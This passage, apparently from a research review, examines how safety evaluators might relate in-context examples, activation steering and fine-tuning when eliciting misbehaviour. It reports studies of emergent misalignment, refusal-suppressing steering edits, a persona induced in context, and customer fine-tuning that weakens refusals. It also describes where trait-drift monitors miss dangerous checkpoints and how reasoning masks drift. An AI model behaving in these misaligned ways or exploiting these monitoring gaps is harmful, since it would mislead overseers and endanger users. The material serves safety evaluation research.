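The crossover is a poor measure of elicitation distance for dangerous behaviour, because few safety cases could hold if the behaviour occurred 50% of the time. A 1% threshold corresponds to log-odds of about −4.6, which the second model reaches after roughly 12 examples. Using its crossover of 64 examples would therefore overstate the distance more than fivefold.

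### How well the formula fits

The main experiments used five traits that training normally suppresses: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. For each trait, a public data set supplies 1,000 statements, and the model must answer yes or no to whether it would say each one. The answer that fits the trait is "yes" for half the statements and "no" for the rest. Each prompt held up to 128 answered questions, formatted as a chat between a user and an assistant, followed by a new question.

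The researchers built each steering vector by taking the model's average activation on answers that fit the trait and subtracting its average activation on answers that oppose it. One unit of steering adds this vector once, at a single layer. They tested every combination of 29 steering strengths and 25 prompt lengths, averaged the results over 100 random prompts for each combination, and fitted the formula's four constants to the 725 averages.

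They checked the fit by leaving out a few neighbouring strengths at a time and predicting the results they had left out. In Llama-3.1-8B, the predicted probabilities correlated with the measured ones at 0.98, and the predicted crossovers with the real ones at 0.97. The figures were 0.98 and 0.91 for Qwen-2.5-7B, and 0.97 for both in Gemma-2-9B. Llama-3.1-70B also reached 0.98 on the probabilities. The formula did less well (0.87) on traits the models already tended to express, such as an interest in science. It reached 0.96 on a task unrelated to personality, learning scrambled labels for the sentiment of financial sentences.

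This is an impressive fit for a formula with four constants, but it mainly shows that the formula can fill gaps between measurements of a behaviour already studied under both pressures. The researchers refitted all four constants for every pairing of model and data set. The 70-billion-parameter Llama took on the traits after far fewer examples than the smaller models usually needed, so the constants evidently don't carry over from one model to another. Nobody has yet used constants from one trait or model version to predict results for another. The paper's text doesn't list the fitted values of *a* and γ, so it gives no typical number of examples per unit of steering.

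A correlation between probabilities is also a poor test of how well the fit predicts rare behaviour. Many of the averages lie near 100%, and mistaking a rate of 1 in 1,000 for 1 in 100 would hardly affect the correlation. An evaluator concerned with rare failures would want to check the fit in log-odds at the low end of the curve.

Within one model and one behaviour, the formula could still save a good deal of testing, much as heating electronic parts in an oven shortens their life tests. Raising both sides of the crossover equation to the power 1 − α gives a straight line in *m*. In the invented model with *b* = −8, the crossovers at one, two and three units of steering are 36, 16 and 4 examples. Their square roots are 6, 4 and 2, so the line reaches 8 at zero steering, which predicts a crossover at 64 examples. A tester could therefore find the crossovers on short, steered prompts and use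 them to predict the one on long, unsteered prompts. The published checks mostly interpolated between strengths, so this extrapolation needs a separate test.

### When steering is too strong, or has no effect

The formula holds only over a limited range of steering strengths. In Llama-3.1-8B, the range was roughly −3 to 3 units for the three dark personality traits and −1.5 to 1.5 for the two nihilistic ones. With much stronger steering, the rate of trait-consistent answers moved towards 50%, even when the prompt contained many examples.

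*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) offers a likely explanation. Transformers repeatedly rescale their activations to a standard size, so a large enough steering vector dominates what remains after the rescaling. The researchers prove that the output then stops depending on the prompt. A model in that state gives the same mix of yes and no to every question. Since "yes" fits the trait for exactly half the questions, any fixed mix scores 50%.

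A return to chance therefore does not show that a model has become neutral. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem in its own tests. Large doses of steering acted directly on the answer token, and balanced labels cancelled the effect, so steering falsely appeared to do nothing. Open-ended replies would reveal the problem sooner because they turn into nonsense.

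Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that, in a simplified model, any steering, even moderate steering, worsens general next-word prediction. Near zero strength, the increase in error grows with the square of the strength. In the real language models they tested, error plotted against strength also formed a U-shaped curve. The likelihood of most individual words related to the steered concept rose to a peak and then fell as probability concentrated on a few words. The share of replies that expressed the concept mostly followed an S-curve, as Bigelow's formula requires, though some outputs broke down into repeated punctuation.

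Their theory gives less support to the formula's other claim, that steering adds the same amount to the log-odds on every prompt. In the simplified model, the relationship between steering strength and a concept's log-odds can vary by context and need not be linear. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) raises a related doubt, with evidence that small transformers trained on artificial tasks represent each possible task as a vector, weighted by the task's probability. Adding a fixed vector to such a representation would change the probability, rather than the log-odds, by a fixed amount. The formula's good fit in larger models is evidence that steering adds to the log-odds, but Bayes' rule alone doesn't guarantee this.

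Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, came close to testing the claim directly by applying the same steering vectors in single-turn chat and in an agent set-up with tool descriptions and several turns of transcript. If the agent set-up only added a constant to the log-odds, it would shift the dose-response curve sideways without changing its shape. A sideways shift accounted for most of the difference between the two settings in the five cases Pinto analysed in detail, but in three of them the size of the shift varied along the curve.

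The direction of the slide also depended on the model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the strength needed for half the full effect rose from 4.8 in chat to 5.9 in the agent set-up. For Gemma-3-12B, it fell to 62% of the chat value. When Pinto steered Qwen2.5-7B to stop refusing, the strength needed fell from 17.0 to 6.2, so a tester who calibrated the steering in chat would have overestimated the agent's resistance almost threefold. A comparison at a single strength would not have helped, because the effect on Llama as an agent ranged from 7% to 111% of the effect in chat, depending on the strength.

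The effect of steering also varies between prompts, which averages don't show. Earlier work found that vectors built by the same subtraction method push 30% to 50% of inputs the wrong way, according to *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026). Azizi and colleagues trace the problem to a few directions in which a tiny push causes large and erratic changes. These directions account for only 1% to 5% of a typical vector's squared length, and removing them improved open-ended results in all 25 conditions tested. Bigelow and colleagues note that their formula fits averages better than raw results. A safety case has to consider the prompts on which a model is easiest to push, which a single value of *a* doesn't describe.

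For some models and behaviours, steering can't be converted into a number of in-context examples. Steering had no clear effect on phi-4-mini, another model that Bigelow and colleagues tried. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* found a similar problem with narrowly specified behaviours, such as including a particular string of characters. On the most specific language targets, Gemma-2-9B scored 0.14 out of 4 both without steering and with a subtraction vector at its best strength, but about 2.9 when the prompt described the target. In these cases *a* is close to zero, and no amount of steering matches the prompt.

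Other behaviours respond to steering but don't increase steadily with its strength. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) found that steering for persistence only suppressed the model's usual behaviour, at every strength. Steering for eagerness to use tools made performance worse at moderate strengths and produced a qualitatively different pattern at high ones.

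Even where the rates match, prompts and steering may change the model differently inside. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) compared a model's activations on the same reply with and without a prompt to show a trait. In Llama-3.2-3B, a sycophancy prompt changed the activations a lot at some tokens and barely at others, whereas ordinary steering is equally strong at every token. Heyman and Vandeputte then trained a form of steering that imitates a prompt by varying its strength from token to token, and it outperformed existing steering methods. An evaluator who wants to use steering in place of a long context would probably do better with this kind, though nobody has fitted Bigelow's formula to it.

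### Examples that change unrelated behaviour

Bigelow's test questions closely resembled the examples in the prompt. Safety evaluators also worry about examples that change behaviour on other subjects, as narrow fine-tuning does in emergent misalignment. Berczi, Kim and colleagues produced such an effect without changing any weights, as described in *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*. They filled prompts with harmless questions and answers about Adolf Hitler's life, written in the first person without naming him. In one answer, the speaker was born in Austria near the German border. They then asked the model who it was and, in separate conversations, asked it unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

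Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as Hitler half the time after about 6 facts and nearly always after 10 to 15. The rise followed the S-curve of Bigelow's formula. Meanwhile, the model's average alignment score on five unrelated questions, which another model graded from 0 to 100, fell from about 92 to 53. On a broader set of 38 questions, it fell from 91 to 74. GPT-4.1 also took on the identity, but its score on the unrelated questions stayed above 70 even with 32 facts.

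GPT-4.1's rate of identifying as Hitler levelled off at about 90%, but Bigelow's formula always approaches 100% as examples accumulate. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) applies the same formula to models that learn a graph's structure from their prompts, and adds a floor and a ceiling so that the curve can level off below 100%. An evaluator should probably do the same, because wrongly fixing the ceiling at 100% will distort the other constants in the fit.

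The kind of example matters a great deal. Fine-tuning on lists of German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names can shift a model's persona, but putting up to 90 of them in a prompt had essentially no effect. Berczi and colleagues suggest that examples work when they point to a character the model already knows well from its original training. That might also explain why 100 harmful medical exchanges in a prompt barely affected the model Kaplan tested, since bad medical advice doesn't point to a particular character. If so, γ depends on what the examples imply as well as their number.

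The team also proposes adding a term for fine-tuning to the sum of log-odds. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the Hitler facts and then filled its prompt with ordinary assistant answers. These answers recovered 68% of the lost alignment after two passes through the training data, but only 14% after five. A sum would explain this if each pass moved the starting log-odds further, but it wouldn't explain why, after one or two passes, the first four to eight ordinary answers made the model more likely to identify as Hitler. The researchers think the question-and-answer format resembled the fine-tuning data and triggered the persona before the content could counteract it.

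The two routes may not lead to quite the same failure either. In a reply to a reader, Berczi describes prompted personas as largely role-play, in which the model infers that the user wants a character. Early experiments suggest that fine-tuned models adopt the persona more fully. A model that is role-playing might drop the persona when a task has real consequences, and a test containing only questions couldn't show whether it would.

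### How real contexts differ from rows of examples

In Bigelow's main experiments, every example supports the same trait, and each one is a clear yes or no. Most exchanges in real use say nothing about whether the assistant is a narcissist, and many show it behaving well. The derivation suggests how to handle a mixture. If *N*₊ examples support the trait and *N*₋ oppose it, the evidence becomes

$$\gamma N^{-\alpha}\,(N_{+} - N_{-}), \qquad N = N_{+} + N_{-}$$

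With the invented constants, 100 examples that all support the trait add 10 to the log-odds, but 60 that support it and 40 that oppose it add only 2. A context with more examples of good behaviour than bad would make the model safer than an empty prompt. By this estimate, a test whose examples all support the trait is much harsher than ordinary use of the same length, and an evaluator could treat it as a worst case.

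But Bigelow and colleagues didn't test mixed prompts, and Berczi and colleagues found one that doesn't follow the rule. They combined equal numbers of Hitler facts and ordinary assistant answers, which should cancel out under the rule, and put tags around the Hitler facts. When the test question had the same tags, the model identified as Hitler almost every time. Without tags, it stayed closer to an ordinary assistant. Moving the tags to the assistant answers reversed the result. The model had learned to treat tagged and untagged questions differently, so the overall balance of examples predicted its answers to either kind poorly.

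Something similar could happen by accident. In a long working session, an agent might behave well at nearly every step but cut corners whenever it uses one program. Counting good and bad steps would suggest that the session had made the agent safer, even though its behaviour with that program got worse. An evaluator should therefore group the evidence by circumstances before applying any formula.

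Another difficulty is that real contexts can be far longer than the 128 short examples at which the main experiments stopped, and predictions for longer contexts depend heavily on α. For instance, 10,000 examples supply about 8.8 times as much evidence as 128 if α is 0.5, but about 5.7 times as much if α is 0.6. Two curves that look almost the same within the tested range could therefore differ greatly at 10,000 examples.

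The researchers also wrote the examples in these experiments, whereas in a natural conversation the model writes most of the assistant's replies itself. A bad reply then acts as another in-context example, making further bad replies more likely, so a model near its crossover could cross it without any further push from the user. Measuring how far models drift this way in practice takes experiments on natural conversations.

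## Do steering and fine-tuning move a model in the same way?

Steering and fine-tuning can push a model's internal state in similar directions, but the number of fine-tuning steps that matches a given amount of steering depends on the model, the data and the training method. Two models' internal states can also shift by the same amount while the models differ greatly in how often they misbehave. A reliable conversion between steering and fine-tuning would be useful because testers can apply and remove steering in seconds, but customers change models by fine-tuning them.

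### What the mathematics allows

In simplified form, a layer of a language model multiplies an incoming activation *h* by a matrix of weights *W*. Steering changes the activation by Δ*h*, which changes the layer's output by *W*Δ*h*. Fine-tuning changes the weights by Δ*W*, which changes the output by Δ*W h*. The next layer receives only the output, so one change can have the same effect as the other. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) derives such a correspondence for the type of layer found in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. It holds for small changes, and its error grows with the square of their size.

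A fixed steering vector adds the same amount on every prompt, whereas the change from fine-tuning, Δ*W h*, depends on *h*. Even steering that adapts to the prompt can't copy every fine-tune. Adila and colleagues consider a block that outputs *x* + *F*(*x*). Suppose *F* keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so the block outputs 2 for an input of 1, and −1 for an input of −1. If fine-tuning doubles *F*, the outputs become 3 and −1. Steering that multiplies the whole sum by 1.5 gives 3 and −1.5, and steering that adds a fixed 1 gives 3 and 0. All three changes produce the same output for the first input, so testing only that input wouldn't distinguish them.

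Trained steering comes close to fine-tuning in practice. Adila and colleagues trained input-dependent adjustments to the activations and came within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning's accuracy on average, while training 0.04% as many parameters. The fixed vectors that safety testers normally use are less flexible. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) tested such vectors on image and video generators. On one video model, the vectors produced 112% of the gain from reinforcement learning. They produced only 68% to 83% of the gain from supervised fine-tuning that had taught a model to draw fictional people it couldn't draw before. Steering may therefore imitate training best when the training brings out something the model can already do.

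*Why Steering Works* (2026) describes weight updates, LoRA and steering in one framework based on log-odds, much as Bigelow and colleagues did for steering and in-context examples. But its experiments mainly concern sentiment and style, and evidence from such ordinary tasks doesn't establish whether steering and fine-tuning affect unsafe behaviour in the same way. Studies that examined models' internals while fine-tuning made them misaligned are more relevant.

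### Drift along seven traits

In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) built a direction for each of seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, sycophancy, confidence and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that encouraged it and five that discouraged it, and paired each prompt with 30 questions. They recorded the model's activation just before its reply, averaged the 150 activations from each set of five prompts, and subtracted one average from the other. The trait direction *d* is this difference scaled to length one.

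Testers build ordinary steering vectors in the same way, so the team was able to use the seven directions both to push a model and to measure its movement. To choose which layer to measure, the team steered at several layers and picked the one where the replies changed most while remaining coherent.

During fine-tuning, the researchers saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, every ten steps. They ran each checkpoint on 115 neutral prompts and averaged the activations. If *h̄*ₖ is the average at step *k* and *h̄*₀ the average before training, the drift along trait *t* is

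$$\Delta s_t = \frac{(\bar{h}_k - \bar{h}_0)\cdot d_t}{\|\bar{h}_0\|}$$

Drift divided by the length of the original activation is in the same unit as a steering strength stated as a fraction of that length. The length differs between the models by a factor of up to 80.

The team used LoRA to fine-tune four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four data sets: insecure code, bad medical advice, mathematics problems, and a mostly benign mixture that included some harmful requests with answers. Each run made two passes over 1,000 examples, which took about 125 steps. Three runs for each pairing of model and data set produced 48 final profiles of seven numbers each. A single axis explained 78.6% of the variation among these profiles. As models drifted along it, they scored as less harmless, less helpful and more power-seeking.

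Some of that 78.6% is an artefact, because the trait directions overlap. In simulations where the drifts were equally long but pointed in random directions, one axis still explained up to 54.5% in 95% of cases. The remaining 24 points are good evidence of a shared direction. Leaving out any one data set also hardly moved the axis. The cosine between the old and new axes, which is 1 for identical directions, never fell below 0.989.

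### A monitor for dangerous checkpoints

The researchers then fitted a statistical predictor for each model to estimate the rate of misaligned answers from the seven numbers. They measured the true rate by asking each checkpoint 72 open-ended questions and having GPT-4o grade the answers. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its usable answers were misaligned. On 468 checkpoints from three data sets not used in the fitting, the monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous ones (1.8%) and wrongly flagged 5 of 251 safe ones (2.0%). Those checkpoints came from only 36 training runs, so the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from 0.4% to 3.6%.

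The monitor's accuracy depended heavily on which directions it used. With seven directions unrelated to safety, such as humour and formality, it missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and with seven random directions it missed 43.9%. With only the dominant axis, it missed 18.9%. Nghiem and colleagues also tested a persona vector, a single direction for an evil character, built using Chen and colleagues' method of contrasting activations during evil and helpful replies. With this vector, the monitor missed only 3.7% of dangerous checkpoints but raised false alarms on 25.5% of safe ones.

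These results support using internal drift to decide when to run expensive behavioural tests, but they don't show that drift gives advance warning. In 16 of the 24 runs that became dangerous, the monitor first raised an alarm at the same checkpoint where the answers crossed the 6% line. The alarm came earlier in four runs and later in the other four.

The monitor also has to be fitted on dangerous examples. When the team left every harmful-advice data set out of the fitting, the monitor missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. When they also left out a data set of stories about extreme sports, it missed 68%, because three of the four models then had almost no dangerous checkpoints left for the fitting.

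### Harmless training moves a model too

The researchers also used the extreme-sports stories to test whether drift is a sign of danger. The original stories were first-person accounts that endorsed reckless behaviour. GPT-4o wrote a cautious story for each of the same prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned separate copies of each model on the two versions. The table gives the length of the seven-number drift at the end of training, as a fraction of the original activation's length, and the share of misaligned answers.

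| Model | Drift, reckless stories | Misaligned answers | Drift, cautious stories | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.23 | 26.4% | 0.08 | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 22.2% | 0.41 | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.28 | 7.4% | 0.18 | 0.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.39 | 21.7% | 0.12 | 0% |

The cautious stories moved Llama almost twice as far as the reckless ones moved Mistral, yet Llama gave no misaligned answers and Mistral gave them about a quarter of the time. A distance of 0.4 therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed rate of misaligned answers, even among models of similar size. The monitor still did well on these runs, missing 6 of 96 dangerous checkpoints and falsely flagging 2 of 216 safe ones. It had a separate predictor for each model and used the pattern across the traits as well as the total distance.

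### Why steps are an unstable unit

Nghiem and colleagues also repeated the three held-out fine-tunes with all the weights free to change. Under LoRA, drift along the dominant axis built up over about 60 steps. Under full fine-tuning, it had levelled off by step 10, the first checkpoint after the start, and may have done so sooner. The drift went in nearly the same direction under both methods, with a cosine of at least 0.91 on every dangerous run.

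Adjusting for step size would make this mismatch worse. The learning rate sets the size of each step, and the full fine-tunes used a rate no more than a quarter of LoRA's. Multiplying steps by learning rate would therefore turn a sixfold difference into at least a 24-fold one. The monitor fitted to LoRA runs also underestimated the danger of the fully fine-tuned models and missed 21.7% of their dangerous checkpoints.

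The effect of a given number of LoRA steps also depends on the adapter's rank, which controls how many weights it can train. In a separate comparison on bad medical advice, insecure code and sycophantic examples, the team varied only the rank. The average rate of misaligned answers was 7% at rank 4, 23% at rank 16 and 29% at rank 128. Qwen's rate rose from 0% at the lowest rank to 23% at the highest, so a tester using the same number of steps could find it either safe or badly misaligned, depending on the rank.

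The same amount of drift can mean something different after 50 training steps than after 500. The researchers trained the models for 626 steps on Alpaca, the set of everyday instructions used in the hair-trigger experiments. The models stayed below the 6% line throughout, but an alarm based only on distance along the dominant axis flagged about 69% of the checkpoints. The researchers then built a new alarm that also used the step count and the distance moved per step, and fitted it with another long, harmless run. It raised no false alarms on Alpaca for three models and flagged 2.8% of checkpoints for Gemma, while catching every dangerous checkpoint in a 626-step run on risky financial advice.

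### Larger models and models that start misaligned

A conversion has to work on other models, and the monitor did so only some of the time. Fitted on the four smaller models, it missed none of the dangerous checkpoints of Phi-4, a model with 14 billion weights, and raised false alarms on 7.4% of the safe ones. On the 14-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5, it missed all 55 dangerous checkpoints, while a simpler linear predictor missed 34.5% of them. The fitting data included the 7-billion-weight Qwen 2.5, so unfamiliarity with the model family can't fully explain the misses. Refitting the monitor on the larger model's own training runs cut the misses to 16.4%.

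The monitor also flagged none of the models that were misaligned before the monitored training began, whether the threshold for calling a model dangerous was 5% misaligned answers or anything up to 30%. This is probably because it measures change since the start of training, so it doesn't count misalignment that was already there. Refitting the monitor didn't solve the problem. With the threshold at 15% or lower, the refitted version flagged every checkpoint. At 22%, it missed 21% of dangerous checkpoints and falsely flagged 10% of safe ones.

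A small drift is reassuring only if the evaluator knows that the original model was safe, which is a serious limitation for anyone who fine-tunes someone else's model. The same applies to a distance measured in units of steering, since a model already close to misbehaving needs less steering to misbehave.

### Equal behaviour from different weights

The experiments above compare how training methods change activations. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, instead tested whether a steering change lasts through further training. They first wrote the change into the model's weights. One edit suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and another made answers shorter. They applied each edit to five models with 3 to 14 billion weights, and trained separate copies with SFT and with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second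 model trained on people's preferences scores the answers.

The table gives the percentage of 100 harmful requests that each model refused.

| Model | Original | After the edit | After further SFT | After further RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97 | 8 | 63 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96 | 1 | 51 | 1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98 | 4 | 45 | 3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99 | 12 | 86 | 14 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60 | 4 | 62 | 10 |

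Glass and colleagues express the loss as the share of the edit's effect that later training undid. In Llama-3.1-8B, the edit lowered refusals by 95 points and SFT restored 50 of them, a loss of 53%. Averaged over the five models, SFT removed 69% of this edit's effect and RLHF removed 2%. SFT removed about 27% of the brevity edit's effect on average, but the effect lasted fully in the three Llama models, lost most of its strength in Qwen and disappeared in SOLAR.

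SFT restored refusals while leaving the edit to the weights almost entirely intact. The researchers measured how strongly the edited weights acted along the steering direction before the edit, after it and after further training. On a scale from 0% (edit intact) to 100% (edit fully reversed), the average was 0.4% across all 20 runs and 1.0% for the refusal edit under SFT. No run reached 2%. Runs in which behaviour recovered more didn't reliably show more recovery in the weights (the correlation was 0.23, which could easily be chance).

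A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model refuses whenever two internal routes contribute more than 2 in total, and the routes originally contribute 3 and 0. An edit that reduces the first to 0 stops the refusals. Later training could bring them back by returning the first route to 3 or by raising the second to 3 instead. The refusals would look the same in both cases. The results fit the second possibility, though Glass and colleagues didn't identify the new route or establish whether the model already had it.

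Training changed the weights about 2.9 times as much along the steered direction as along random ones. But in the runs where the researchers could directly compare these changes with what the edit had removed, the two were almost at right angles (average cosine 0.07), so the changes did very little to restore what was removed.

Two models can thus have the same refusal rate, one because nobody ever steered it and the other because SFT compensated for a steering edit that is still there. As with the hair-trigger models, equal answers don't guarantee an equal response to further pressure. Glass and colleagues suspect that the old steering direction no longer controls the recovered refusals, but they didn't test this by steering the models again. If they are right, a conversion fitted before a customer fine-tunes the model could fail afterwards, even if the model's answers hadn't changed.

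### Why the two training methods can't be compared here

Glass and colleagues present the SFT and RLHF results separately and make no formal comparison, because the set-ups differed in several ways. SFT ran for 1,024 steps and RLHF for about 420, the SFT learning rate was ten times the RLHF learning rate, and the data came from different collections. The 69% and the 2% are therefore not evidence that SFT is a much stronger pressure than RLHF.

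SFT also supplied much more evidence in favour of refusing than RLHF did. About 0.1% of the 262,144 SFT examples, or roughly 260, contained an explicit refusal. The RLHF data had a similar share of relevant prompts, but the training used only the prompts, and the model wrote its own answers. At 256 prompts per step, the training used around 100 relevant prompts in total. If the edited model answered each one once and refused at its initial average rate of 6%, RLHF would have had only about six refusals to reward, though it could also penalise harmful answers.

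The data may therefore explain much of the difference. The researchers did not vary the number of refusals in either data set, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the edit would have survived if both methods had pushed equally hard against it. We also can't derive a rate such as "1,000 steps of SFT cancel so much steering", because a different 1,000 steps, without those 260 refusals, might cancel very little.

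### Testing the measuring instrument first

A model's score varies even when nobody has changed the model, which is a problem for all such comparisons. To address this, Kaplan first ran a null test in which each of 40 versions of the models answered every question twice. The difference between the two sets of answers should have been zero. On the questions about resources and access, it averaged 0.6 percentage points across the versions, though for any one version it was typically about 3 points in either direction. The 95% interval excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

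The noise determines the smallest drift that a test can reliably detect. Kaplan sets this limit at 2.8 standard errors, a change that a standard significance test would catch 80% of the time. With 30 questions in six wordings each, the limit was about 3 points for Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning on. It was about 6.5 to 11 points for Llama and for Qwen with reasoning off, because their answers varied more. Detecting a 5-point drift in those cases would take 50 to 140 questions. Most of the noise came from the models' randomness, so a better grader would hardly help.

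The second check uses known doses, set by the share of harmful answers in the medical training data. Training steps are a weak unit of measurement here, because behaviour ranged from almost normal to badly misaligned after the same amount of training.

Kaplan measured the models' internal state using code from Nghiem and colleagues. In the table, the internal column shows Qwen's drift along the power-seeking direction as a percentage of the drift in the fully harmful fine-tune. The other two columns show the fall in aligned answers as a percentage of the 43-point fall with reasoning off. In all three columns, zero is the value for the fine-tune on correct advice.

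| Harmful share of training data | Internal power-seeking drift | Fall in aligned answers, reasoning off | Fall in aligned answers, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 11% | 0% |
| 50% | 49% | 35% | 2% |
| 75% | 71% | 71% | 3% |
| 90% | 94% | 84% | 20% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 28% |

With reasoning off, the answers and the internal readings rose together, although the answers lagged when little of the training data was harmful. With reasoning on, the answers hardly changed until 90% of the training data was harmful. The model's medical advice followed the same pattern. After training on 75% harmful answers, it gave harmful advice on 42% of new medical questions with reasoning off and 2% with reasoning on. The jump at 90% comes from a single training run, but the results at 95%, 99% and 100% are consistent with it.

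In Llama, which doesn't reason before answering, the internal readings shifted earlier than behaviour did. At a 75% harmful share, the power-seeking reading had reached 94% of its full value, but the fall in aligned answers had reached only 61% of its full size. An evaluator who assumed the two move in proportion would have overestimated how badly this model behaved.

The readings also need to be compared with those from a model fine-tuned on harmless data. Fine-tuning on correct advice accounted for about two-thirds of the shift towards power-seeking between the original Qwen model and the fully harmful one, so comparing only those two models would overstate the effect of the harmful answers. Repeating the same fine-tune with a different random seed also shifted some readings by about 20% of their full value, so a single run gives only an approximate figure.

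### How reasoning keeps drift out of the answers

A few sentences of reasoning hid much of the drift. Kaplan cut off the model's reasoning after a fixed number of tokens and made it answer. At a 75% harmful share, aligned answers fell by 21 points with no reasoning but by only 5 points after 256 tokens. At a 100% share, they fell by 40 points with no reasoning, 20 points after 256 tokens, and 17 points when the model was allowed up to 4,096 tokens.

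The content of the reasoning accounts for much of this, but perhaps not all. Kaplan replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of filler, either repeated dots or a repeated sentence. At a 75% harmful share, the fall was 23 points with no reasoning, 15 with either filler and 5 with real reasoning. The filler's effect is uncertain because it was statistically clear in only one of four comparisons.

The model doesn't seem to have planned to misbehave and then hidden it, since misaligned reasoning came before an aligned answer in under 2% of replies. Kaplan suggests that the harmful training, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning. Reasoning might also let the earlier safety training take effect again. One could test the first explanation by fine-tuning on harmful answers that include reasoning and checking whether the protection disappears.

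Another possible explanation is that reasoning raises nearly all the scores towards 100%, where differences look smaller in percentage points. In log-odds, the shift at a 75% harmful share was about 1.7 with reasoning off and 0.3 with it on, so this compression explains little of the gap. At a 100% share, the two shifts were much closer, so compression explains most of the gap. Reasoning thus protected the model well when most of the data was harmful, but poorly when all of it was.

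When converting between fine-tuning and steering, the reasoning setting matters as much as the number of steps. With reasoning on, every harmful share up to 75% matches zero steering, so the conversion can't distinguish between those shares. An evaluator should fit the conversion with reasoning off, where the answers change with the harmful share. This is also a realistic condition, because many operators shorten or disable reasoning to save money. The evaluator then has to check the result with reasoning on, because Kaplan didn't steer the models, and steering might bypass the reasoning in a way that fine-tuning didn't.

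### A unit of steering in steps

The most direct way to convert between steering strength and fine-tuning steps would be to steer with the drift itself, which is the difference between a fine-tuned checkpoint's activations and the original model's. A tester would add this difference to the original model's activations and adjust its strength until both models misbehaved equally often. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) computes its steering vectors by this kind of subtraction, using a model and its LoRA fine-tune. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives one model a trait through its system prompt, trains a second model on the first one's filtered outputs, and tracks how closely the second model's drift aligns with the first one's steering vector during training. Applying both methods to the same checkpoints would give a curve of steering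 strength against training steps.

Until someone measures that curve, the figures from Nghiem and colleagues allow only a rough estimate. In Llama 3.1 8B, reckless stories produced a drift of 0.57, and LoRA drift in these experiments built up over about 60 steps. A steering strength of 0.5 would then correspond to roughly 50 LoRA steps, or fewer than 10 steps of full fine-tuning. In Mistral and Qwen, the drift ended at 0.23 and 0.28, so no number of steps on this data would match that steering strength. Overlap among the seven directions could inflate Llama's figure by a factor of up to about 1.8, and the drift figures leave out any movement outside the seven traits.

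Even this estimate equates only distances, and the behaviour doesn't match. When the team steered Mistral along the trait directions at a strength of 0.5, a judge comparing replies could barely detect a change in the trait, with an average score of 0.52, where 0.5 means no difference. Fine-tuning moved Mistral less than half as far but made 26% of its answers misaligned. In Kaplan's Qwen model, aligned answers fell by the 43 points while the model moved only 0.043 further along the power-seeking direction. The tests differ, so the comparison is loose, but an evaluator who converted by distance alone could badly underestimate the effects of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes many layers, and the trait readings probably capture only part of that change.

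A unit of steering can therefore be converted into training steps only for one model and one training recipe, with the adapter rank, learning rate and data all fixed. The model should start out aligned, and the tester should fit the conversion to behaviour with reasoning off. LoRA runs on open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters are the best candidates, because their drift has a fairly stable direction and is slow enough to measure. Full fine-tuning would need checkpoints within the first ten steps. None of the three studies tested a model with more than 14 billion parameters, and the failure on the larger Qwen 2.5 is a reason to refit the conversion for every new model, even a bigger one from the same family.

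## How far does customer fine-tuning move a model?

Even with a reliable conversion into fine-tuning steps, an evaluator would still need to know how much a customer's fine-tuning changes the model. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can leave a model's refusals of harmful requests almost intact or remove most of them within 25 steps, depending on the model, the examples and the training settings. Most of the evidence concerns these refusals, but harmless data sometimes also causes broader misbehaviour.

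### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that customers can weaken a model's refusals without meaning to. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and Llama-2-7B-Chat directly, with one pass through public sets of everyday instructions, including Alpaca and Dolly. GPT-4 then graded the models' replies to harmful requests from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. After training on Alpaca, the share of replies graded 5 rose from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama. After training on Dolly, it rose from 4.5% to 23.9% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.6% to 12.1% in Llama.

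Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning became easier to get past the models than most others, so a test without those subjects would have underestimated the change. The Llama runs in these figures used the officially recommended learning rate and batches of 128 examples, and higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage to safety. Extra passes through the data didn't always increase the damage, possibly because overfitting also made the model worse at writing harmful answers.

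The same experiments allow a rough comparison between a tester's fine-tuning on harmful data and a customer's fine-tuning on ordinary data. Five steps on ten explicitly harmful examples raised Llama's harmfulness rate to 50%, about three times the rate after one full pass through Alpaca. The harmful run used a higher learning rate, which accounts for some of the gap. An evaluator might still hope that harmful data always gives a cautious estimate of the effect of harmless data, and that models that resist harmful data will also resist harmless data.

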